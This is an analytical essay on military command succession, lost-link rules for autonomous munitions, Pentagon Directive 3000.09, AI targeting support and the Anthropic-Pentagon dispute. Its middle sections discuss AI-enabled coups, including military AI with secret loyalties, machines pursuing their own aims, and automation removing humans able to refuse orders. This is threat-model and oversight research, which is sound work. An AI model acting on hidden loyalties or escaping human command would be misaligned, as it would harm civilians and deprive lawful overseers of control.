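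The three service chiefs had no more formal authority over the country's nuclear forces than Yazov, their superior. They used their technical control to stop others from giving orders, and did not claim a right to launch anything themselves. Their conduct can be read as a case where people took charge because they had technical control, and the result was good. But it supports a broad permission to take protective actions, and gives much less support for letting an operator choose targets.

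In November 1995, while President Boris Yeltsin was having a heart attack, his head of security illegally took the nuclear briefcase and reportedly said, "Whoever has the button has the power." Tertrais lists this among many failures in nuclear control. The plotters of 1991 had at least one button but very little power, because the people who ran the system would not work for them.

### Objections to the argument

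Suppose the sergeant sees a missile that will hit his post in 40 seconds. He has no time to look for the captain. A standing right of self-defence, which applies even under weapons hold, lets him shoot down the missile without becoming a commander. But that right should end with the immediate danger. It would not justify hunting for the launcher an hour later in case it fires again.

Self-defence leaves some difficult cases unsolved. An enemy warship just outside the approved area might be about to fire on a ferry full of evacuees, and the sergeant might be the only person who can stop it. Many people would want him to attack, and an inquiry might well find that he was right, though he would have to accept that it might not. But a good justification for one attack would not give him the authority to command. Nobody else would have to obey him, and he could not use the same justification for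 his next target.

An operator may understand the weapon much better than any available officer, which is a good reason for the officer to listen to him. That knowledge is less useful for deciding whether to attack. He may know exactly how the munitions recognise a warship, but not that a ceasefire began 20 minutes ago or that a friendly submarine is in the area. If technical knowledge is essential, a force can require it of everyone in the line of succession, as the US Navy does for nuclear submarines.

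A harder problem is that banning attacks without a commander gives an enemy more reason to kill commanders, because one missile could silence both a headquarters and all its weapons. Letting whoever can operate the system take charge would reduce that incentive, but it would also reward the theft of passwords. A list of deputies, each with authority to act under stated conditions, would reduce the incentive without rewarding theft. Iran named several replacements for every senior post for much the same reason.

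If a force has not listed its deputies, and the enemy kills the brigade's leaders so that nobody else has authority, the sergeant's restraint may cause his own side to lose a battle. Commanders should know about this risk when they decide whether to name their deputies. The rule still seems better than allowing every operator to decide for himself that the chain of command has broken down, because operators will sometimes be wrong about that, particularly if an enemy is trying to deceive them.

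The argument also depends on there being a lawful line of command. If a war destroys it completely, the survivors may have to organise a new one. The senior soldier present could reasonably lead them at first, because he has standing under existing rules and others can identify him. Access to a console does not strengthen his claim. Protective actions should continue until the survivors agree on a leader, although a unit under constant attack could not survive for long through those actions alone.

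A lawful chain of command can also begin to act unlawfully. This is a realistic possibility, since Tertrais counts severe political crises affecting nuclear security or control in four of the nine states that have built nuclear weapons. If a legitimate commander orders a massacre, his appointment does not oblige the sergeant to carry it out. The sergeant may refuse, and may also recall munitions already on their way to the victims. He might even be justified in using force against the people carrying out the massacre, on the same grounds as in the ferry case. But being able to log in to the system does not entitle him to take command of the brigade.

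### When stopping is dangerous

Protective actions need less authority than attacks because they usually leave more choices open. If the sergeant recalls a munition by mistake, a commander can often send another, but she cannot bring back a ship's crew killed in a mistaken attack. This is a good reason to let even very junior people recall weapons, though whether it applies depends on what the weapon was doing.

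Suppose a missile-defence battery is protecting a port, and its software marks an approaching airliner as hostile. An operator who shuts down the whole battery saves the passengers but leaves the port undefended. If a missile arrives two minutes later, the shutdown may lead to more deaths than it prevented. It would be better to cancel the attack on that one aircraft and have a human approve each further shot. If the system can only be on or off, someone should have decided in advance which risk to take, because the operator will not have time to work it out.

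Stopping a system can also be a way of seizing power. The KGB could take away Gorbachev's control of the nuclear forces by disconnecting him. A forged order to cease fire could leave a city undefended before an air raid. An operator should therefore need stronger proof to switch off a defence than to recall a munition from a doubtful target. The power to stop an attack should not include the power to lock out the rightful commander.

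None of this helps if the operator has also lost contact with the weapon. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by ARI, a campaign group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, points out that autonomy is especially valuable when communications are down, which is also when no human can step in. The sergeant's permission to recall a munition would then be useless unless the munition had its own instructions to stop.

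### Removing the people who can refuse

The coups of 1961 and 1991 depended partly on whether officers would obey. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) argues that automation could remove that check. An army carries out a large order by breaking it into smaller ones. "Take this island" becomes an order to prepare landing craft and eventually to hit a particular target. People at each stage normally obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse if it is manifestly unlawful, so a corrupt order from the top may not reach every weapon.

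Torges describes a process that begins at the front. One crewed aircraft directs several drones, replacing human wingmen who could have hesitated. Then a lead drone takes a broad task, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divides the work among the others. If machines take over more of the command levels above it, a single person could eventually direct the whole force. Torges thinks the danger grows well before that point, because each person removed from the chain leaves an attacker with fewer people or systems to compromise.

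He identifies three ways in which someone or something could exploit this:

- an outside enemy could hack the systems that control large parts of the force;
- the people still in charge could use it to stage a coup;
- the machines themselves could make catastrophic mistakes or pursue aims of their own.

Torges expects armies to adopt autonomous systems even if nobody wants the concentration of power, because the systems don't tire and a country whose rival has them may feel it has to follow. He draws three groups of safeguards from nuclear command.

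| Safeguard | How it works | What could go wrong after a headquarters is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Authentication and hardened systems ensure that the force acts only on genuine orders | The rightful successor may not have the codes |
| Containment | No single person or system can reach too much of the force, and the parts do not share one weakness | Nobody may be able to stop every part at once |
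| Soundness of command | More than one party must approve the use of force, or those lower down can refuse on narrow grounds such as legality | One of the people who must approve may be dead |

The last column, which is not part of Torges's analysis, shows why his safeguards need an emergency plan. A force that splits its drones among five commanders to limit the damage from a coup could struggle to enforce a ceasefire if two of those commanders are out of contact.

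Torges expects leaders to welcome the measures for integrity and containment, which protect their control, but to resist those for soundness, which constrain them. Russia after 1991 fits this fairly well. According to Tsypkin, Yeltsin and then Putin apparently left the nuclear command system as it was, but reorganised the agencies that protected the president and ran his communications. They guarded more against a president being cut off, as Gorbachev had been at Foros, than against a reckless president. However, Russia is only one country, and much of its system is secret.

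Independent judgement can also lead officers to join a coup. Challe's coup began with officers who refused to accept their government's policy, and Mentré used his own judgement when he joined them. Perfectly obedient machines under de Gaulle's control would have made that coup harder, but they would also have made it much harder to resist de Gaulle if he had broken the law. Whether automation makes a coup more likely therefore depends a great deal on who controls the machines at the start.

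Designers could program a weapon to reject certain orders, which is one form of Torges's third safeguard. A fixed boundary is fairly easy to enforce this way. Judging whether an order is unlawful is far harder, and a weapon that misjudged an order might refuse to defend people.

### Coups with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is an earlier, broader paper from Forethought, the research organisation that also published Torges's essay. It argues that anyone seizing power has traditionally needed many people to cooperate, but that advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one leader. The paper warns that a powerful head of state could push for military systems that put his commands first despite legal limits.

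The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber attack. Someone could stage a coup with less capable systems, such as a few hundred armed drones, but those could not run a country afterwards. According to Forethought's shorter summary, the likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI. The summary lists three dangers. AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader, they could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most useful ones.

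A secret loyalty in a military AI would bypass most of the safeguards for a disrupted chain of command. The brigade commander could be alive, properly appointed and using the right codes while her munitions were set to respond to someone else's signal. Authentication confirms her identity but doesn't detect whether the weapons have a secret loyalty.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, strengthening oversight of AI companies, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would spread control more widely, but a leader could abuse them by putting allies in charge of the audits and removing opponents in the name of preventing a coup. Using several suppliers makes a single hidden loyalty less dangerous, but it also means that more companies can interrupt service.

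Forethought and Torges want to preserve some human ability to refuse. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, gives reasons to doubt this will work. It predicts that people in very fast decision systems will become bottlenecks and try to keep up by approving decisions in bundles, relying too much on the AI's recommendations, or changing the system's settings without permission. Human control would then be largely an illusion.

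This forecast is more plausible for missile defence than for a decision to overthrow a government, which a soldier may have hours or days to reconsider. But if it is right, a person in the chain will not be much of a check unless he has time to think. An operator who changes settings just to keep up is also a poor choice to receive authority by default. Widening the munitions' target area could instead require two people acting together.

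## What may the weapon do when it loses contact?

The sergeant in the hypothetical case can recall a munition only while his console can reach it. Once the link fails, the munition's behaviour depends on what its designers built and what its commander set before launch. They can have it return, wait, continue towards a target a person has already chosen, or select new targets within preset limits. From 2012, a sentence in US Defense Department policy explicitly barred one group of weapons from selecting new targets after losing contact. The department removed that sentence in 2023, but other parts of the policy still have most of the same effect.

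### Permission and authority

A careful commander makes a weapon's permission state match her legal approval at launch, but the two can later differ, so four combinations are possible.

| | The commander's approval still covers the attack | The approval no longer covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The software permits the attack | The weapon hits a warship she meant it to hit. | The weapon can still strike after a ceasefire, or with a fishing boat beside the target. |
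| The software blocks the attack | The weapon flies past a lawful target, and the ship escapes. | The weapon holds its fire, as it should. |

When a weapon loses contact, no sensor can detect whether the commander's approval still stands. The software can only check substitutes, such as the time, the weapon's position and whether an expected signal has arrived. Designers therefore can't rule out both wrongful attacks and wrongful restraint, as in the always/never dilemma in nuclear command.

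A commander whose communications are jammed keeps her authority, but she can no longer restrict what the weapon may do if a ceasefire begins or a ferry appears. That is a good reason for software to narrow the weapon's permission automatically when contact fails, but not to widen it, since nobody has approved anything new.

### Return, wait, continue or choose again

| Response to a lost link | Military case for it | Main risk |
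|---|---|---|
| Return to a set point | The force keeps the weapon, and nothing attacks unsupervised. | An enemy can drive weapons away with a jammer, or follow them back to the launch crew. |
| Wait, usually by circling | Many outages are short, and the commander keeps all her options. | The battery runs down, and the enemy has longer to shoot the weapon down. |
| Continue to a target that a person has already chosen | A person has judged that target, and late jamming can't save it. | The surroundings may change, or the software may start tracking the wrong object. |
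| Select new targets within preset limits | Jamming gains the enemy very little. | Nobody can correct a mistaken identification or call off an attack. |

Returning makes most sense for an expensive drone that can land. Many loitering munitions can't land, so they would have to crash somewhere harmless instead. A returning weapon also has to pass its own side's air defences, whose crews may be out of contact too. The Tornado that the Patriot battery shot down in 2003 was on its way back to base. If jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, the weapon may not find its way back.

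A weapon that waits for contact to return may run low on battery first, so someone has to decide what it will do then and load that instruction before launch.

Armed forces have long accepted weapons that continue to a chosen target without a link after launch, such as "fire and forget" missiles. The risk depends heavily on how long the weapon operates without contact. If an officer selects a warship and the link fails three seconds before impact, very little can change. If it fails 20 minutes before impact, the warship may have sailed behind an island, and the next ship to come out may be a ferry.

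In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement separately from "last mile targeting", which is for weapons that have only limited autonomy or lose their connection. They argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI will not always apply to another. That is true here, since someone can object to software that picks a ship out of a whole class and still accept software that steers a weapon the last 500 metres to a ship an officer picked.

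Some weapons are allowed to select new targets from launch, so losing the link doesn't change what they may attack. Giving a weapon that permission only when the link fails would be much worse, because an enemy could then expand what it may attack just by jamming the link.

A commander can also combine the responses. She might instruct her munitions to finish an attack on a chosen ship if impact is less than ten seconds away, and otherwise to circle for 15 minutes before ditching in an empty patch of sea. Wood and colleagues point out that whether the use of a system is permissible usually depends far more on the context and limits of use than on the system itself. The same munition could therefore carry one set of instructions for a busy harbour and another for the open ocean.

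### What the Pentagon's directive required, and what it requires now

Directive 3000.09 distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not select and engage new targets if communications became degraded or failed. Such a weapon could still attack a target "previously selected by an authorized human operator", and the rule did not stop it from waiting or returning.

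Three senior officials could approve an exception to the rule for a weapon, once before formal development and again before fielding. The department's May 2017 amendment to the directive changed only titles and references, so the rule stayed in force until the department reissued the whole text in January 2023.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No specific rule, but a weapon with an autonomous mode generally needs senior review |
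| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| A weapon that cannot keep within those limits | Must end the engagement or "seek" operator input before continuing | Must end the engagement or "obtain" operator input before continuing |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons meet these standards | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
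| Supervised defensive weapons that need no senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms on the spot | Also those defending them from elsewhere over a network, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| General standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The same |

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) omits the lost-communications sentence. It instead exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, annotated the new one in *Noteworthy* (2023) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He reads these words as making clear that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs a review. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when an enemy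 jams it has such a mode, so officials have to approve it, much as they would have had to under the old text.

The deletion still matters in one respect, because the old rule required designers to prevent a particular behaviour, while the new exemption depends on what they intended. Suppose a badly designed drone locks on to a new ship after its link fails, and nobody meant it to. It has no intended autonomous mode, so it might never have gone to senior review. Other provisions should catch the fault, because the directive counts jamming and degraded communications as causes of "failure" and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The substance has changed little, but an engineer who could find the answer in one sentence of the 2012 text now has to work it out from several paragraphs.

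### Ending an engagement or getting an answer

The rule on ending an engagement applies when a weapon can't complete the engagement within its limits on time, place and other factors. A lost link alone doesn't trigger it. If a munition is chasing a warship that leaves the approved area, the munition must break off or get an operator's input. If the link is down, it can't get that input, so it must break off.

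The change from "seek" to "obtain" may be important here. A weapon that sent a request and got no reply has arguably sought input but has not obtained it. Scharre does not comment on the change, and the drafters may have meant nothing by it, but the new wording is safer when the link is broken.

A munition that stays within its area and time limits can keep attacking without breaking this rule, even if it has been out of contact for hours. Scharre concludes from the paragraph that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography", but the directive sets no maximum duration or area.

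Supervised defensive weapons depend on the link in another way. The 2023 text defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even after a failure. Scharre notes that the old text kept these weapons close to people, who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. The new text lets them work at a distance. Jamming counts as a cause of failure, so a remote weapon that operators can stop only over one easily jammed radio arguably does not meet the definition and would then need senior review. It is unclear whether the department reads the definition this strictly.

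A unit cut off from headquarters can't load new software that lets a weapon operate outside the exemptions unless it has specific approval. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, must make sure that nobody modifies a weapon to do so without that approval. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review requirements in cases of urgent military need, but an isolated unit would find it hard to request a waiver.

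Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons and finds that the 2023 version "revises, but does not radically change" the 2012 policy. The finding about limited change seems correct for lost links, because both versions mainly regulate how officials approve a weapon and leave designers and commanders to decide most of what happens after it loses contact.

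### The update that President Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September, and thinks the update could radically change the American approach. In a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum places accountability for AI with the military chain of command, not with outside regulators.

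As of early October 2026, the department does not seem to have published a new directive. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without announcing it. In April, it approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex. The 2023 version is still the latest one the public can read.

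The memorandum gives mixed guidance on lost links. It defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority passes, which doesn't support letting whoever is at the console take over. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. A weapon out of contact doesn't meet that requirement during the outage. But the memorandum also calls for systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance even outside intended conditions. A weapon that stops when an enemy jams it is not very robust in this sense. The new directive would have to specify which quality matters more when a weapon can't have both.

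The April doctrine points towards more autonomy. It foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and it raises the possibility that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts may be accurate, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future. Neither covers what happens when the human monitor loses contact with the system.

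### Shrinking at once and returning slowly

A link often fails intermittently. A jammer may block the signal for half a minute, let it through for two seconds and block it again. If permission to attack returned each time the signal did, the munition would keep switching between armed and disarmed, and nobody would have time to check what it was doing.

A safer rule would shrink the weapon's permissions as soon as contact fails and restore them slowly, after contact has been steady for a while and a human has given new approval. Engineers use the term hysteresis when the condition for switching something off differs from the condition for switching it back on. For example, a thermostat may turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that the boiler doesn't keep starting and stopping around a single temperature.

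The times in this example are invented. The munition needs 60 seconds of unbroken, authenticated contact before anyone can restore its permission to attack.

| Time | What happens | What the munition may do |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The link is working. | Attack approved classes of ship |
| 14:00:10 | The signal disappears. | Watch and record, but not start an attack |
| 14:03:00 | A clean signal arrives. | Watch and record; it would also accept a genuine recall order |
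| 14:03:02 | The signal disappears after two seconds, and the count of clean seconds goes back to zero. | Watch and record |
| 14:07:00 | A clean signal arrives and lasts. | Send pictures to the console, and accept a recall |
| 14:08:00 | The count reaches 60 seconds. | Request a new approval |
| 14:09:30 | An officer with authority has looked at the pictures and approves. | Attack approved classes of ship |

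The two-second signal at 14:03 does not restore permission to attack. It is far too short for anyone to check whether a civilian ship has arrived, and an enemy could easily have created the gap in the jamming on purpose. If a jammer paused for two seconds in every 30, it would create 600 gaps in five hours. If each gap restored permission, the munition could start an attack during any of them, for a total of 20 minutes.

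A genuine order to stop the weapon should take effect even if contact returns for only two seconds, unless the weapon is defending people and stopping it could also cause deaths.

Sixty seconds of clear contact show that the radio works, but not that the person at the other end has the authority to approve an attack. The last step, rearming the munition, therefore requires an officer with that authority. A sergeant who has regained contact could recall the munition at 14:07 but could not rearm it at 14:09.

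In the example, the link came back for good at 14:07, but the munition could not attack for another two and a half minutes. Such a slow recovery might let a warship escape. The same settings would be useless for a battery facing missiles that arrive in two minutes, so its commander would need a much shorter count or a permission that did not depend on the link.

### Would jamming create safe areas?

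If munitions must do nothing when they lose contact, an enemy who knows this rule can put a jammer beside every headquarters and ammunition depot. The rule would then protect the places that a force most wants to hit, and would put the side that follows it at the greatest disadvantage.

There are several answers to this, though none removes the problem.

- The rule only stops new attacks. A munition can still finish an attack on a depot that an officer selected before the link failed.
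- A jammer gives away its position by transmitting. A commander can approve it as a target beforehand and send a weapon that homes in on its signal.
- A second link on a different frequency, or through another drone, makes an area harder to jam completely.
- The force may have artillery, missiles or crewed aircraft that don't need the link.
- The commander can decide before launch that weapons may select targets in one small area without contact, because she has good reason to think that no civilians are there.

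The last answer accepts the objection for some places. It relies on the commander's knowledge of the area instead of a live link, so, like a looser weapons control status, it suits an empty stretch of sea far better than a town. A force that expects constant jamming will be tempted to use this exception everywhere.

### The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

A reported Russian attack shows how hard it is to establish from the outside what a weapon did on its own. On 6 July 2026 a drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* relays a New York Times investigation, which reported that people directed the drone to the station and that software then selected a specific target there. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and found a small Nvidia computer and software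 that appeared to use visual recognition. They believed the target was a set of propane tanks.

The strike and the deaths are the best-established part of the account. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead and nine injured, and the later investigation raised the death toll to three. The computer is physical evidence that other experts could check, although the people who examined it included officers from one side in the war. It is less certain that the software chose the tanks. Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but an operator might have marked the tanks on a screen and left the software to follow them. The account also does not establish that the operators had lost contact, so it is evidence that drones with this ability may be in use but does not confirm that a weapon attacked after its link failed.

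Even with a complete record, people could disagree about whether the weapon was autonomous. If the target was the petrol station, the operators chose it and the software only picked the aim point, but if the target was the tanks, the software chose it. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions. According to Outlook India, states did agree in September on basic elements of a definition and will consider next steps at a United Nations conference in Geneva in November.

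The definition makes little difference to who should answer for the deaths, because people sent an armed drone to a petrol station, whichever part of the station the software aimed at.

### The duty to call off an attack

Cherry and Johnson write that American commanders must cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified, contains a similar duty, including for targets with special protection such as hospital ships. One good use of an instruction to wait is to suspend an attack while someone checks whether it would be lawful.

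To stop an attack, somebody has to notice the problem, somebody has to decide, and the order has to reach the weapon. A lost link can break any of these steps. If only the command channel fails and the munition keeps sending pictures, the commander can watch a hospital ship sail into the area and be unable to recall the munition. The law doesn't demand the impossible, but she should still try whatever else is available, such as warning the ship by radio, asking another unit to relay the recall, or having someone shoot the munition down.

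If the weapon also stops sending pictures, the problem may not become apparent to anyone. A commander could then claim that the duty never arose because she saw nothing. Accepting that argument on its own would reward forces for buying weapons that don't report back.

Article 57 also applies before launch. Planners must do everything feasible to check that their targets are military, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. If they expect jamming, they should also expect to lose the ability to cancel the attack, and the commander should approve it only if it would be lawful without that ability. This may mean limiting the attack to a smaller area or a shorter period, or using a different weapon.

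Lawyers could also disagree about what counts as "the attack". If it is the whole six-hour mission, the commander who launched it has a continuing duty that she can't perform while the link is down. If each strike is a separate attack, the checks must happen when the munition selects a ship, when no human is there to make them. Under either reading, compliance depends on the limits she set before launch.

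Software can cancel some attacks even though it doesn't hold the duty to cancel them. It can break off if a second vessel comes within 300 metres of the target, or if a ship is broadcasting a civilian identity signal. But many small fishing boats carry no such transmitter, and an enemy warship could broadcast a false signal. Whether the harm to a fishing crew would be excessive compared with the value of sinking a warship depends on a judgement about how the battle is going, which a munition out of contact can't get. The 2023 directive requires officials reviewing a weapon before development to verify that its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. That check should include what happens after the link fails.

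### The twenty munitions out of contact

When the missile hits the brigade headquarters after one hour, the munitions stay in contact with the sergeant's console, which is still working. Their software receives a strong signal and changes nothing. A rule triggered by a lost link therefore doesn't take effect when the commander is lost. To cover that case, the munitions' permission would have to expire unless someone entitled to renew it did so.

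If an enemy jammer also cuts off the console after two hours, the munitions still have four hours of permission left. If the brigade is American, Directive 3000.09 does little to stop them. The commander approved two classes of warship, and the directive does not count a general class of targets as a "specific target group" selected by an operator. The munitions are therefore autonomous weapons, which officials should have approved before development and again before fielding. The old rule on lost communications would not have covered them, because it applied to semi-autonomous weapons. The rule on ending an engagement does not apply either, as long as the munitions stay within the 10 by 15 km area and the six-hour limit.

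Four hours is too long, because a fishing boat travelling at 8 knots can cover the 5 km from just outside the area to its centre in about 20 minutes. What the commander knew about civilian boats when the link failed is out of date by then. If fishing crews use these waters, her order should have stopped new attacks as soon as contact was lost. It could have let a munition finish its attack if a person had confirmed the target ship and the munition was seconds away from it. The others could circle for 20 minutes in case the link came back, then ditch at a spot she had chosen.

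She could reasonably have been less strict if the area was closed to civilian shipping and she had recent evidence that it was empty. Even then, 20 minutes of continued attacks would be much easier to justify than four hours.

The difference matters in the third hour, when the warship enters the area with a fishing boat alongside. The sergeant may have full authority to call off an attack, but he can't reach the munitions. If their permission to attack has already narrowed, the fishing crew is safe from them. Otherwise, the crew's survival depends on whether the software can recognise a small wooden boat next to a large steel ship.

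The captain and the radio link both return in the fourth hour. The sergeant can recall any munition still flying as soon as he has contact. To resume attacks, the captain must prove who he is, check what is in the area now, and give a new approval. Time lost to jamming should not extend the original six hours, because the commander approved attacks until a set time, not for a set number of hours in contact.

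## What happens to decision-support systems when a commander or supplier drops out?

A decision-support system only makes recommendations, so it can't attack on its own if its commander dies. But if staff keep passing those recommendations to the artillery after losing the commander who used to approve them, the recommendations have in effect become orders. The company that supplies the software can also drop out, or refuse to let the armed forces use it in certain ways. The Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, have been in court over such a refusal since March 2026.

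The rules on lost contact in the previous section do not apply to decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets.

### How a recommendation becomes an attack

In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, analysts ask a decision-support system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts from people nearby, then returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, which pair aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions. If the target is about to move, the analyst can ask for options that use only what is already in the area. The only bomb available there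 may have a larger blast, so the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that the usual American checks, including positive identification and legal review, still come before the commander's approval.

The software's settings affect the decision well before it reaches the commander. Some of them look technical but contain choices that belong to her.

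| Step | Setting | Command choice it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which sources count, and how old they may be | How much uncertainty to accept |
| Nomination | The permitted kinds of target, and the confidence needed to list one | What the force may attack |
| Ranking | The weight given to each kind of target | What to attack first |
| Strike options | The level of expected civilian harm that requires higher approval | How many civilian deaths to risk, and who decides |
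| Review | The checks that staff must complete | How sure to be before attacking |
| Approval | Whose login can turn a recommendation into an order | Who may order an attack |

Suppose a commander insists on personally approving any strike expected to kill more than five civilians. The system produces 40 options, and 12 are over her limit. A major raises the limit to ten to clear the backlog, and eight of the 12 now go through as routine. He has taken the decision on those eight strikes away from her, possibly without looking at any of the targets.

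### When staff lose their commander

Suppose the brigade commander in the hypothetical case also had a targeting staff, who were in another building when the missile hit her headquarters. Their screens still show a new list of targets every few minutes, ranked by her priorities. Normally they would send her ten targets and she would reject three, perhaps because she knew about an evacuation that wasn't in the data. Now a major sends all ten to the artillery in the usual format. The gunners fire because they can't tell that nobody approved the targets.

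Her priorities only determined which targets the software showed her first, and did not commit her to attacking them. The major may still sincerely believe he is doing what she wanted, since the list reflects those priorities. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people already tend to trust these systems too much and leave the thinking to them, and the temptation must be greater when the person who used to disagree with the list is gone.

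When a commander drops out, her staff can keep working. A unit can attack a target she had already approved, within the limits she set, provided someone checks that nothing important has changed. A new target needs approval from her successor or someone she gave that power to, however well it fits her priorities. Until one of them is available, the staff can update the target list and remove doubtful entries, but they should not loosen the system's settings.

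Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement involving AI-generated targets. Under that rule, the gunners could have refused an order with no name on it. The Pentagon would also need to name a deputy, or staff under pressure might leave the dead commander's name on the form.

### The pace of the 2026 campaign against Iran

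According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. They say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, according to Pentagon data they cite. The 1,000 figure counts listed targets, so it does not show how many of them American forces attacked that day or how many a commander rejected.

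How long reviewers can spend checking each target depends on how many people share the work. At a thousand targets a day, a single team working around the clock would have 86 seconds for each, which seems too little for a proper check, while 50 teams would have 72 minutes. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a goal among intelligence officials of using Maven to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would leave the same 50 teams three minutes for each. In Gaza, according to +972 Magazine, Israeli reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person flagged by a system called Lavender, though the Israeli military disputes parts of that account.

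The software's accuracy is also unclear. In US Army evaluations in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That 40% error rate can't be applied directly to the 1,000 targets, because the tests are two years old and measured object recognition, not the errors that remained after human review. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct. The campaign's best-known mistake, a strike on a school that killed 156 people, seems to have had more to do with outdated intelligence and disconnected databases than with a specific AI error.

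The campaign shows how quickly work would pile up if a commander were out of reach, though none of this suggests that American commanders were, or that their staff acted without them. At 1,000 targets a day, about 40 new targets would be waiting if the person who approves strikes were unavailable for an hour. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such systems (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). It is even less likely to be enough if the person giving it has no authority to do so.

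### Starlink and the power to withdraw a service

A supplier has more power over a military operation when the system needs the supplier to keep working. A satellite network does, because its users can't keep a spare copy of it. The Starlink outage that stopped the US Navy's boats was accidental, while Elon Musk's cut-off in Ukraine was reportedly deliberate. A unit that loses its connection may not know which has happened, so it needs a fallback that works in either case.

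If the armed forces hold a copy of an AI model, they could keep using it even if its supplier went bankrupt, as long as they also had the computers and electricity to run it and the legal right to use it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes their dispute with its maker, Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous attacks. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another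 supplier.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

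On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The war with Iran began the next day. The Pentagon had up to six months to phase out Anthropic's model, Claude, and meanwhile used it in the war.

The evidence before the court suggests why the dispute did not interrupt the service. Once Anthropic hands its model over to the department or a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask it. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The company has no technical means of enforcing the bans in its contract. Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, but the government did not rebut it. By the second ruling, the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate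 a model already in service, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
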